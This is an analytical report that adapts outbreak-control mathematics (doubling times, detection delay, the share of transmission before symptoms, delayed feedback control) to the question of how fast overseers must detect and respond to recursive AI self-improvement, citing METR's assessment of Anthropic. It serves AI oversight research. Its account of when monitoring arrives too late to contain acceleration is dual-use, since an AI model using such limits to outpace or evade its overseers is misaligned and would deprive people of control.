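# Detection delay and growth rate in monitoring for runaway AI self-improvement

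## The problem and its basic terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this feedback compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Nobody knows whether one will happen. If one does, the companies, outside evaluators and governments that oversee AI research will need time to notice the acceleration and more time to slow it. AI progress will continue in the meantime, so the practical question is how quickly they must notice and act.

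Public health agencies face the same kind of race, because an epidemic keeps growing while patients wait to see a doctor, laboratories test samples and officials choose a response. Epidemiologists have studied in detail how the growth rate and the length of these delays determine whether officials can contain an epidemic. Part of their arithmetic applies to any quantity that grows in proportion to its own size, whether that is the number of infections or the number of automated researchers.

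The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of runaway self-improvement in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument implies repetition, with one AI system creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on.

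For decades, runaway AI self-improvement was speculation. The September warning *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. At Anthropic, one of those companies, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Self-improvement can be fast when the gains are in software, because a company can put an improved AI system to work on its research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

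Some experts view these developments more calmly. According to *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, some observers compare AI research tools to modern programming languages or digital spreadsheets, which made people faster without starting a self-improvement loop. The participants did not agree on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. The two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the question. CSET concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. If so, overseers cannot rely on having a forecast that everyone accepts, and they may have to detect the change after it has begun, when every day of delay matters.

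### The chain from a change to a response

Seven events mark the way from the start of an acceleration to an action that slows it, and time passes between each one and the next:

1. A change begins. For example, AI systems start to find improvements to their successors faster than before.
2. The change shows in an indicator, such as a test score or the share of research that AI carries out.
3. Someone measures the indicator.
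4. Someone analyses the measurement and has a usable result.
5. The result reaches a person or body able to act.
6. That person or body decides what to do.
7. The action takes effect.

Detection latency is the time from the start of a change to the moment someone able to act knows of it. Response time runs from that moment until an action slows the change. Total delay is the sum of the two.

Two more terms describe the middle of the chain. The checking interval is the time between scheduled measurements. If evaluators test every three months, a change that appears the day after a test goes unmeasured for almost three months. If changes are equally likely to appear on any day, the average wait is a month and a half. Turnaround time is the time from taking a measurement to having a usable result.

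Because the delays add up, overseers gain most by shortening the longest one. In an invented example, an indicator moves four weeks after the change begins, the next quarterly check comes up to 13 weeks later, analysis takes two weeks, reporting takes one, the decision takes three, and the action needs four weeks to take effect. The total is at most 27 weeks. Checking every four weeks instead of every 13 cuts the maximum to 18, while halving the analysis time saves one week.

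Real chains can be long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the pace of research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). As part of that work, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This judgment became public 113 days after 15 July. That figure only roughly indicates detection latency, since people inside Anthropic may have heard METR's view sooner, and the models may have crossed the threshold (if they did) before 15 July.

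The reporting link can be slow even where nothing is secret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days in a public database built largely on media reports. For AI research, the third link is difficult because outsiders often cannot take the measurement. Public benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, cannot show how far AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

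### How much grows during a delay

The growth rate, r, is the proportional increase of a quantity per unit of time. When r stays constant, the quantity grows exponentially, reaching e^(rt) times its starting size after a time t. The doubling time, T, is the time the quantity takes to double, and it equals ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. At a growth rate of 5% a day, T is about 14 days.

During a delay of length L, the quantity therefore grows by a factor of

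**2^(L/T)**

If cases in an outbreak double every 3 days and health officials take 7 days to act, cases grow by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about 5, in that time. If officials take 15 days, cases double five times and grow 32-fold. Roughly doubling the delay therefore makes the outbreak more than six times as large.

Suppose that a company's AI workforce, the amount of research labour its AI systems can supply, doubles every 3 months. It grows 16-fold in a year, but only about 12% during a 15-day delay, which was disastrous in the outbreak. In the formula, growth during a delay depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time, so a response that would be too slow for a fast epidemic could be ample for a slower process.

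The table gives the growth factor for several delays and doubling times.

| Total delay | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

Overseers can also use the formula to find the longest delay they can allow. If they can tolerate growth by a factor F before their action takes effect, that delay is T × log2(F). For fourfold growth, it is two doubling times, or 6 days in the outbreak and 6 months for the AI workforce.

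All this assumes a constant doubling time, which a self-improving process might not have. In an illustrative calculation by Chan and colleagues, which assumes full automation of AI research and no shortage of computing power or data, the quality of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software quality therefore grows about 13-fold in a year, compared with roughly sixfold if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months. An overseer who planned around the initial doubling time would overestimate the time available.

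The doubling time depends partly on the generation time, which is how long one turn of a feedback loop takes. In an outbreak, this is the time from one infection to the next, and in AI research it is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps build. In the simplest case, where each generation is twice the size of the last, the doubling time equals the generation time. A company that cut its development cycle from six months to three would then halve the doubling time, even if each new system improved on the last by no more than before.

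### Baseline-years, pace and headroom

An AI workforce 16 times larger may not make progress 16 times faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work, experiments compete for computing power, and easier discoveries tend to come first. Progress therefore has to be measured separately from workforce size. A baseline-year is one year of AI progress at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The pace multiplier, m, is the current speed of progress divided by that baseline speed. At m = 2, one calendar year brings two baseline-years of progress.

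The reference period comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of that period, and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, as EconoTimes reports. So m was about 2, with a wide margin, for one company and one kind of work in October 2026. Results on well-specified tasks may not carry over to research problems with no clear measure of success. Outsiders can also do little to check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

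Headroom, H, is the amount of progress, measured in baseline-years, between the first detectable sign of runaway growth and the point after which a response no longer works. Progress uses up headroom while overseers are still measuring, reporting and deciding. At a steady pace of m baseline-years per calendar year, the calendar time available is H divided by m.

Suppose the headroom is one baseline-year. Overseers then have twelve months from the first detectable sign at m = 1, six months at m = 2, and about five weeks at m = 10. If m is 2 and 113 days pass before someone able to act learns of the sign, the same interval as in the METR case, about 0.62 baseline-years are used up. The remaining 0.38 lasts roughly ten weeks at that pace, and the decision and the action must both fit into that time. If the pace rises in the meantime, the headroom runs out sooner. Six months at a steady m = 2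 use one baseline-year, but six months in which m climbs evenly from 2 to 4 use one and a half.

Headroom is much harder to estimate than pace because both of its ends depend on the overseers. They can add headroom with an indicator that moves earlier, which brings the first detectable sign forward, or with a response that still works against more capable systems, which extends the other end. Any figure for H therefore holds only for a particular indicator and response.

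### Earlier uses of outbreak models

Several researchers have applied parts of this reasoning to AI. Burtsev (2026) comes closest in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology. That number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and an outbreak grows when it is above 1. Burtsev's version is χa/σ, where a is the boost that a gain in AI research ability gives to the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives a company's process of testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if χa/σ is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

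Two of Burtsev's results are relevant to detection. First, amplification just above the threshold is so slow that an observer could hardly tell it from ordinary acceleration, while a company below the threshold can also make fast progress by spending more. A steep benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence of whether the threshold has been crossed. Second, however much research a company does, the amplification rate cannot exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of the development cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a half-year cycle, amplified gains can double no faster than every six months. The delay in this model is part of the feedback loop and slows growth. The model does not include an overseer, whose delay would give growth more time.

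In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use statistics to calculate how many successive improvements an observer must see before concluding that improvements are arriving at a rising rate rather than a constant one. They assume an ideal observer who sees every useful idea and the time it arrived. Real overseers see manuscripts, model releases and incomplete records, often late, so the calculation is close to a best case for the analysis stage. It does not cover reporting or response.

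Abraham and colleagues use the methods of outbreak surveillance most directly, but they study harm from AI systems already in use, such as vehicle crashes and deepfake fraud, and not the speed of AI research. They correct counts of AI incidents for reporting delays, adjust them for how widely people use the systems, and sort each type of incident into one of six phases, from no evidence of occurrence to rare and under control. They found that statistical models alone could not determine an incident type's phase and that expert panels had to make the final decision.

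No published work appears to have combined the growth rate of automated AI research with overseers' detection delay and response time, as epidemiologists do for outbreaks. The comparison below therefore draws on separate literatures, mainly on epidemic control, on feedback and delay, and on measuring AI progress.

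## How delay and growth rate decide whether an outbreak can be contained

Whether officials can contain an outbreak depends on how many people each patient infects, how quickly those infections happen, and how many of them happen before anyone can notice.

### Reproduction number, generation time and growth rate

The reproduction number, R, can change during an outbreak. The basic reproduction number, R0, is its value at the start, when everyone is susceptible and nobody has acted against the disease. Officials contain an outbreak by bringing R below 1 and keeping it there until transmission ends.

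R gives the size of each generation of infections relative to the last, but not how soon the next generation arrives. That depends on the generation time, Tg. If every infection took exactly Tg to pass on, cases would multiply by R in each generation, and the growth rate r would follow from

**R = e^(r × Tg)**

Real generation times vary from person to person. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006) proved in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* that the formula above therefore gives an upper bound on R for any observed growth rate. This is because people who pass an infection on early speed up an epidemic more than people who pass it on late slow it down. A common alternative for diseases with widely varying generation times is R = 1 + r × Tg. In American cities in 1918, influenza grew at about 20% a day, and a later household study estimated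 its generation time at 2.85 days. With these figures, the first formula gives an R of 1.77 and the second gives 1.57. A calculation that uses the measured spread of generation times gives 1.73.

Two diseases can have the same R and grow at very different speeds. Hepatitis C has a generation time of around 20 years. In one epidemic that Wallinga and Lipsitch use as an example, it grew at about 9.6% a year, so the second formula gives an R of 2.9. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues, 2021) uses the same R for COVID-19 in France in spring 2020. COVID-19 cases doubled about every 4 days, while hepatitis C infections took about 7 years to double. A month's delay in responding would hardly matter for hepatitis C, but COVID-19 cases would grow about 180-fold in that time.

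Timing also limits which responses can work. In contact tracing, health workers find and quarantine the people a patient may have infected. Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, calculated how slow tracing can be before it fails. They compared several diseases, assuming for each that a patient infects 1.5 others before detection. For influenza, tracing was useless if it took even half a day. For SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread in 2003, health workers could take about three days and still contain the outbreak by tracing fewer than a third of contacts. For smallpox, they had more than nine days. These limits differ largely because a newly infected person becomes infectious after about half a day with influenza, five days with SARS and 15 days with smallpox.

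### Transmission before symptoms

Slow growth helps little if the warning comes late. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) examined why health agencies had been able to contain SARS. They concluded that control depends on R0 and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms appear or from people who never develop them.

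The argument takes a few lines. One infected person infects R0 others on average. Of these infections, θ × R0 occur before symptoms and (1 − θ) × R0 after. Suppose that officials isolate everyone who falls ill, and that isolation prevents a fraction ε of the later infections. The reproduction number becomes

**R = R0 × [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)]**

If isolation is immediate and perfect, ε equals 1 and only the early infections remain, so R = θ × R0. This is below 1 only if

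**θ < 1/R0**

Isolating sick people can contain the outbreak only if each infected person infects fewer than one other, on average, before symptoms appear. If θ is above the limit, no improvement in isolation will be enough, and officials need measures that also reach people without symptoms.

The table shows this calculation for five diseases. The figures for SARS, smallpox and HIV come from Fraser and colleagues. The influenza row combines their θ with the R of 1.73 from 1918. The R0 for COVID-19 is a pooled early estimate that Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues (2020) report in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*. The θ for COVID-19 is an estimate from 40 pairs of patients, cited by Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski (2020) in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*.

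| Disease | R0 | θ | Limit on θ (1/R0) | R with perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | 25–50% | under 0.44 |
| Influenza (1918) | 1.73 | 30–50% | 58% | 0.52–0.87 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 10–25% | 0–2 |
| COVID-19 | 2.9 | 33–50% | 34% | 0.97–1.45 |
| HIV | 5 (upper bound) | over 80% | 20% | over 4 |

Isolating people when symptoms appear could contain SARS by a wide margin. Some estimates of its R0 went as high as 7, and even then perfect isolation would bring R down to 0.77. The same measure could contain COVID-19 only at the lowest estimate of θ, and if isolation prevented 90% of later transmission instead of all of it, R would be 1.16 and the outbreak would grow. HIV spreads slowly, but so much of its transmission precedes symptoms that isolation at that point would fail for any R0 above 1.25. Decades of warning would have been useful only with a test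 that found infections earlier.

Influenza passes the test, but Fraser and colleagues still considered it very difficult to control, partly because a new strain could have a far higher R0 than the 1918 strain. People with influenza are also infectious for only three or four days, so by the time someone finishes the working day and goes home, much of the transmission has already happened.

Delay affects the formula through θ. If patients stay in the community for some days after falling ill, the infections they cause in those days also count as transmission before isolation, and the limit applies to that total. Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* that this holds whether officials find people through symptoms or through tracing.

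Thompson and colleagues measured the effect of such delays on containment, using data on 212 early COVID-19 patients. The average time from clear symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days in early January 2020 to about 2 days by 22 January. With an R0 of 2, isolating patients after two days would have contained the outbreak if θ was below 27%, compared with 50% for instant isolation. With an R0 of 3, θ had to be below 3%, compared with 33% for instant isolation. Above an R0 of 3.2, a two-day delay was too long even if nobody spread the virus before symptoms.

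The value of θ also depends on what officials treat as a symptom. The smallpox figures start from the rash, but a fever comes first. Isolating people when the fever begins would lower θ without any change in the disease.

### A simulation of delay, spread and tracing

The formula describes averages and does not give the chance of containing a particular outbreak. Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues estimated that chance in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (February 2020). In their simulation, each infected person could infect a random number of others, each on a set date. An infection happened only if the infected person was not yet in isolation on that date, so later isolation allowed more infections. People traced by health workers went into isolation as soon as they had symptoms, and others did so after a delay.

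The researchers varied six things:

- the number of cases at the start: 5, 20 or 40
- R0: 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5
- the median delay from symptoms to isolation: 3.43 days, as in Singapore late in the SARS outbreak, or 8.09 days, as in Wuhan early in the COVID-19 outbreak
- the share of contacts traced: 0 to 100%, in steps of 20 points
- the share of transmission before symptoms: under 1%, 15% or 30%
- the share of infections that never caused symptoms: 0 or 10%

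Each combination was simulated 1,000 times. An outbreak counted as controlled if there were no new infections between 12 and 16 weeks after the start, and as uncontrolled if it reached 5,000 cases.

The standard scenario had 20 initial cases, an R0 of 2.5, the short delay, 15% of transmission before symptoms and no symptomless infections. In that scenario, tracing 80% of contacts controlled 89% of outbreaks. With the long delay, which was less than five days longer, the same tracing controlled only 31%. With the short delay but 10% of infections symptomless, it controlled 37%.

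The share of contacts that health workers had to trace to control most outbreaks rose with R0, from less than half at an R0 of 1.5 to more than 70% at 2.5 and more than 90% at 3.5. At an R0 of 1.5, the delay before cases were isolated was the most important factor in whether an outbreak could be contained. At 2.5 or 3.5 with 40 initial cases, containment was feasible only if less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms began.

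The number of initial cases also had a large effect. With five, more than 40% of outbreaks ended without any tracing, partly because patients went into isolation and partly by luck, since many infected people infect nobody. With 40, tracing 80% of contacts controlled fewer than 80% of outbreaks. Each initial case starts its own chain of infections, and all of the chains have to end. If each had a hypothetical 98% chance of ending, all would end 90% of the time with five initial cases but only 45% of the time with 40.

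Hellewell and colleagues made some assumptions that made containment look easier. In their model, isolated patients infected nobody, health workers eventually found every patient with symptoms, and the number of tracers had no limit. Many of the controlled outbreaks had 25 to 100 new symptomatic cases in their worst week, and at 20 contacts each, 100 cases would mean tracing 2,000 people. Scarabel and colleagues found that when tracing capacity is limited, even a short interruption in tracing can cause a contained epidemic to grow permanently out of control, because there may be more cases than the tracers can handle when they return. The Hellewell model also left out social distancing and the quarantine of people without symptoms, both of which would have made containment easier.

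Later research supports the emphasis on speed. In *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, Juneau, Briand and colleagues (2023) reviewed 32 studies and concluded that health workers have two to three days from a patient's first symptoms to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of contacts. They rated the modelling evidence as strong and the evidence from real outbreaks as very weak. All the studies of real outbreaks were observational, which their rating method treats as low-certainty from the start. Biggerstaff and colleagues reported that early estimates of COVID-19's doubling time ranged from 2.3 to 7.4 days, so the whole response had to fit into roughly one doubling time or less.

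### How large an outbreak is when someone first detects it

The 5, 20 or 40 cases at the start of those simulations stand for an outbreak that officials have just discovered. The number of cases at discovery depends on surveillance and on the growth rate.

Czuppon and colleagues modelled this for the Alpha variant, a more transmissible form of the COVID-19 virus first found in a British sample from 20 September 2020. They assumed that testing found about a quarter of infections and that laboratories sequenced 4.2% of the samples, so each infection had a chance p of about 1% of revealing the variant. On average, about 95 people would be infected before one of them was the person whose sample gave it away. That sample came about seven days after infection, and the variant kept spreading in the meantime. The size at first detection is therefore roughly

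**(1/p) × 2^(L/T)**

where L is the delay from infection to sample and T the doubling time. At the R of 1.5 in the model, cases doubled about every nine days, so seven days added a factor of 1.7 and the formula gives about 160 infections. The full simulations gave an average of 159, reached about 46 days after the first infection. Luck made a large difference, and in one simulation in 20 the variant had infected more than 476 people by then.

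In this example, limited sampling was a bigger problem than the seven-day delay. Ten times as much sampling would have cut the expected number of infections at detection to about 16, while halving the delay would have cut it only to about 124. But if cases had doubled every four days, surveillance with the original sampling and delay would have found the variant at about 320 infections.

*Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen* (Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues, 2015) gives a simpler rule for plant diseases. The expected share of plants infected when a disease is first discovered is its growth rate divided by the number of plants that inspectors sample per unit of time. If a disease grows at 2% a day and inspectors check 100 plants every 50 days, or two a day on average, they can expect to find it when 1% of plants are infected. If it grows twice as fast, they have to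 sample twice as many plants a day to find it at the same level.

### What corresponds to these quantities in AI research

Each of these quantities has a rough counterpart in automated AI research.

| In an outbreak | In automated AI research |
|---|---|
| R | The further improvement that one improvement makes possible |
| Generation time | The time from one AI system to the successor it helps build |
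| Symptoms | Movement in an indicator |
| θ | The share of progress that comes before any indicator moves |
| Delay from symptoms to isolation | The time from the first movement of an indicator to an action that slows research |
| Infections without symptoms | Acceleration that no indicator picks up |
| Contact tracing | Checks on other projects that use the same systems or methods |
| Number of initial cases | The number of projects already accelerating when overseers start to act |
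| Size at first detection | The progress already made when someone able to act learns of the change |

The counterpart of θ is the most useful of these. An overseer who waits for an indicator can affect only what happens after it moves, just as isolation at symptom onset cannot prevent earlier infections. Suppose that AI research makes D baseline-years of progress between the start of runaway growth and the point after which a response no longer works. If a share θ of this comes before any indicator moves, the headroom is

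**H = (1 − θ) × D**

If D were two baseline-years (an invented figure) and θ were 25%, the headroom would be 1.5 baseline-years, which would last nine months at a pace multiplier of 2. At the same pace, a θ of 75% would leave only three months. An earlier indicator adds headroom by lowering θ, just as isolating smallpox patients when their fever starts would lower θ for smallpox.

The limit of 1/R0 does not apply to AI self-improvement. It exists because officials isolate patients one at a time while new infections appear elsewhere, and each new patient starts another race between transmission and isolation. Officials can lose some of these races as long as R stays below 1 on average. A company that halts its automated research stops the whole loop at once, so a halt can still work when θ is high if any headroom remains. But there may be only one race, in which case the overseers cannot make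 up for a loss by winning others.

If methods or AI systems spread from one developer to another, the problem becomes more like an outbreak. Overseers would have to stop every project, just as containing an outbreak in the simulations with 40 initial cases meant ending every chain of transmission.

### Where AI research differs from an outbreak

The clearest advantage for overseers of AI is knowing where to look, since frontier research takes place at a small number of companies, whose owners can switch it off. The nearest equivalent in epidemiology is an accident at a known laboratory. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulates such accidents, with a response that includes contact tracing, household quarantine and the closure of most schools within 30 kilometres. At an R0 below 1.5, fewer than 10% of escapes led to an epidemic, mostly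 because nobody had detected the escape. When officials detected it in time, they contained nearly all outbreaks, typically after three infections. If AI research resembles this case, early detection matters more than the size of the response. The comparison assumes that someone will act on the alarm, but a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors.

Companies can also see far more of their own research than doctors can see of an epidemic. They can record what their AI systems do, how much computing power each experiment uses and how quickly new systems improve, so θ could be low for their own staff.

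A rising growth rate makes containment harder. In an outbreak, growth eventually slows as people become immune, and often sooner. Boumans (2021) argues in *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* that R is partly a social quantity, because laws and people's behaviour change it. People who hear of a dangerous disease tend to avoid infection, but companies that hear of a rival's faster progress may invest more in automating their own research.

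In the earlier calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last, so a fixed delay allows more growth the later it occurs. Over the first three months, quality grows by a factor of about 1.6. After three doublings, less than a year from the start, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 in the same length of time. Growth could instead slow if ideas become harder to find. Early data could also make growth look faster than it is. Czuppon and colleagues note that outbreaks which survive tend to be those that happened to grow fast at first, so early estimates of R are often too high. Overseers could similarly overestimate growth if they study only the company with the steepest curve.

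Stopping an outbreak also undoes more than stopping AI research would. Once R is below 1, patients recover and the number of infections falls to zero. A pause in AI research would leave the improved systems and the knowledge of how to build them in place, so a company could resume where it stopped, and it would not have regained the headroom it had used. Many small outbreaks also die out by chance, which an established research programme is unlikely to do.

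Another difficulty is that nobody has measured θ for AI research. Fraser and colleagues point out that health workers can estimate θ for a new disease by tracing the first few hundred infections. No runaway acceleration in AI research has happened yet, so any estimate of how much progress comes before the first sign is a guess until one is under way.

Finally, the company under observation can withhold data. People also withhold information during outbreaks. Juneau and colleagues mention that the British test-and-trace programme, which cost ten billion pounds, may have failed partly because people did not name their contacts. The problem is more concentrated in AI research, because one company may control nearly all the evidence about its own pace. Most of the strongest evidence in METR's October assessment of Anthropic was redacted, which shows how little may reach the public even when a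 company cooperates with an evaluator.

The model of first detection gives a rough estimate of how much withholding data could delay detection by outsiders. If signs of acceleration appear in proportion to the amount of automated research, and outsiders see only a tenth of the signs that insiders see, the research will on average be ten times larger when outsiders first notice than when insiders do. At a constant growth rate, that adds 3.3 doubling times to the outsiders' detection latency. If the AI workforce doubles every three months, outsiders would learn of the change about ten months after the company's own staff.

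## How delay limits attempts to steer a growing process

An overseer can try to stop a growing process once, or to hold it at a chosen pace. A stop only needs to take effect before the headroom runs out. It hardly matters if the data behind it are weeks old, because a full stop works whether the process is slightly or far ahead of the last measurement. OpenAI stopped in this way when it paused its own model training after a security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

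To steer a process or hold it at a chosen pace, overseers must make repeated corrections of the right size, each based on data that are already out of date. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). *Using random testing in a feedback-control loop* (Müller, Derlet and colleagues, 2020) compares steering an epidemic by late case reports to driving a car from the back seat, knowing only the damage from earlier collisions.

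### The longest workable delay

Let x be the distance between a process and its planned path, such as the number of infections above a target. Left alone, this deviation grows at the rate r. Overseers push back with a strength K, in proportion to the deviation as it was a time d ago, where d is the total delay:

**dx/dt = r x(t) − K x(t − d)**

The longest delay at which this can work follows in five steps.

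1. Without a delay, the equation becomes dx/dt = (r − K) x, so the deviation shrinks whenever K is greater than r.
2. With a delay, K must still be greater than r. A weaker correction could not outweigh the growth even if the deviation stood still until the data caught up.
3. For each K above r, there is a shortest delay at which the deviation neither dies out nor grows, but swings back and forth at a constant size. Putting x = cos(ωt) into the equation, where ω is the speed of the swing, and matching the sine and cosine terms gives r = K cos(ωd) and ω = K sin(ωd).
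4. Dividing the second result by the first gives ω = r tan(ωd). Multiplying by d and rearranging gives r d = ωd / tan(ωd).
5. The angle ωd lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and the tangent of such an angle is always larger than the angle itself in radians. So r d is below 1 at this border, whatever the value of K, and it approaches 1 only as K falls towards r.

The swings grow at any longer delay. Gjurchinovski and Urumov (2010) proved this for a more general equation in *Variable-delay feedback control of unstable steady states in retarded time-delayed systems*. By their formula, the delay for a given K must stay below arccos(r/K) / √(K² − r²).

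Some correction strength therefore works only if

**r d < 1, or d < 1.44 T**

where T is the time an uncorrected deviation takes to double. If it doubles every three months, the total delay must be under 4.3 months. The range of workable corrections narrows well before that limit.

| Total delay, in doubling times | Workable K, as a multiple of r |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 to 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 3.9 |
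| 1 | 1 to 1.7 |
| 1.25 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 1.44 or more | none |

When a correction is too weak, the deviation grows faster than the overseers push it back. Overseers who correct too strongly overshoot, because their delayed data still show an excess after it has gone. They keep pushing and drive the process well below its intended path, and by the time they see the shortfall, they have to make a large correction the other way. Each swing is bigger than the last. A longer delay gives the overshoot more time to build up, so only gentler corrections are safe. Once the delay reaches 1.44 doubling times, any correction strong enough to outweigh the growth is too strong to be safe.

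### What prediction adds and what it costs

If overseers know the growth rate and keep track of their own recent corrections, they can use old data to estimate the present deviation and act on that estimate, which is better than reacting to the old data directly. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (Molnár, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for COVID-19 in the United States, estimating that case data lagged infections by 11 days. In mid-March 2020, the infected population grew from a few thousand to more than a hundred thousand in that time, so a policy that treated the latest figures as current would have been far too weak.

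With a perfect prediction, the limit at r d = 1 disappears. But predicting means multiplying the old reading by e^(r d), which multiplies any error in it by the same factor. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, proved that overseers cannot design this problem away. In a linear system, where effects are proportional to their causes, the worst-case amplification of measurement errors is at least

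**e^(r d) = 2^(d/T)**

whatever rule the overseers follow. Errors at least double when the delay is one doubling time, and grow at least 8-fold at three. A measurement that is 10% off could then lead to a deviation of 80%.

Leong and Doyle illustrate the result with a person balancing a stick on one hand. The eyes and brain take about 0.3 seconds to respond. For a stick 1.5 metres long, their formula gives an amplification of at least 2.6. For a stick a quarter as long, which falls faster, it gives at least 6.7. Looking at a low point on the stick instead of the tip also makes balancing harder, and where the person looks can matter more than the stick's length. A poorly chosen indicator could likewise make a process harder to steer even if the data arrive on time.

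Prediction also requires overseers to know how old their data are. According to *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018), if a process grows exponentially at rate r, no single linear rule with fixed settings can control it at every delay from zero to beyond 2/r (about 2.9 doubling times).

### Steering COVID-19 by daily test reports

*Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) examines whether governments could manage the epidemic using daily counts of new, active and total cases. The model moves people through four stages: infected but not yet infectious, infectious, ill but no longer infecting others, and recovered. Public health measures lower the infection rate at once, but the reported counts reflect the change only after a delay. Casella fitted the model to the outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom in early 2020.

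People appeared in the reports 9 to 12 days after becoming infectious, mostly because they took a test only once they had serious symptoms and laboratories took days to process it. Deciding on and introducing a measure would take another two to four days. Just before the lockdowns, cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days. In all four countries, the reporting delay alone was longer than 1.44 doubling times.

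Governments could still suppress the epidemic, because suppression means stopping growth rather than steering it. They impose strong measures when active cases reach a chosen level, and infections fall if the measures bring R below 1. In the fitted model, lockdown reduced R to 0.64 in China and 0.82 in Italy, but only to 0.97 in the United Kingdom, where new cases levelled off instead of falling quickly.

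The delay determined how early a government had to act. In Italy, active cases peaked at 8 times their level when the government decided to lock down, and in France at 10 times. About 4% of active cases in Italy needed intensive care. At that rate, a hypothetical country with 5,000 intensive care beds could treat the patients from 125,000 active cases. But if cases grew eightfold after the decision, as in Italy, it would have to decide to lock down at about 15,600. Casella warned that politicians who didn't know about this growth might find out too late.

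Mitigation, which the British government pursued until 16 March 2020, is a form of steering. It lets the epidemic continue along a planned path that hospitals can cope with, and adjusts restrictions as reports come in. Casella concluded that this would be difficult or impossible if R was much above 1. To leave some margin for error, he required that the response never amplify a disturbance more than twofold. The delay then has to be under 0.225 doubling times, a far stricter limit than 1.44. With the delays he found, governments could steer only if R was below about 1.1, and halving the delays would raise that limit only to 1.2.

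The margin mattered because nobody knew how strong each measure was. Casella cites estimates that a lockdown might reduce R by anywhere from 10% to 80%. With a delay of even half a doubling time, the strongest workable correction is only about four times as strong as the weakest.

### Why some epidemics are easier to steer

Casella noted that no theorem extends his limit to every possible policy, and later studies found conditions in which steering works despite long delays. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2022) models a government that tries to keep new infections constant by tightening restrictions in proportion to the infection rate observed some days earlier. The paper proves that small deviations die out if the delay is less than π/2 times the average infectious period, and grow if it is longer. (This limit is taken from the proof because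 the theorem itself contains a misprint.) The limit does not depend on R0, and is about 12.6 days for the paper's infectious period of 8 days.

The growth rate does not appear in this limit because the government is trying to hold infections constant. R is then 1, and an excess of 100 cases stays at about 100 if restrictions do not change. In the equation above, r is therefore zero and the condition becomes K d < π/2. On Casella's path, infections are still growing, and an excess of 100 cases grows with them. A gentler rule could tolerate a longer delay but would correct deviations more slowly.

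Averaging the data makes them less noisy but also older. Galante and colleagues found that this smoothing can reduce the longest workable delay from 12.6 days towards 8. Late indicators cause a similar problem. In their model, a rule based on the number of hospital patients is always stable, but one based on the number in intensive care, which patients reach later, can become unstable if it reacts too sharply.

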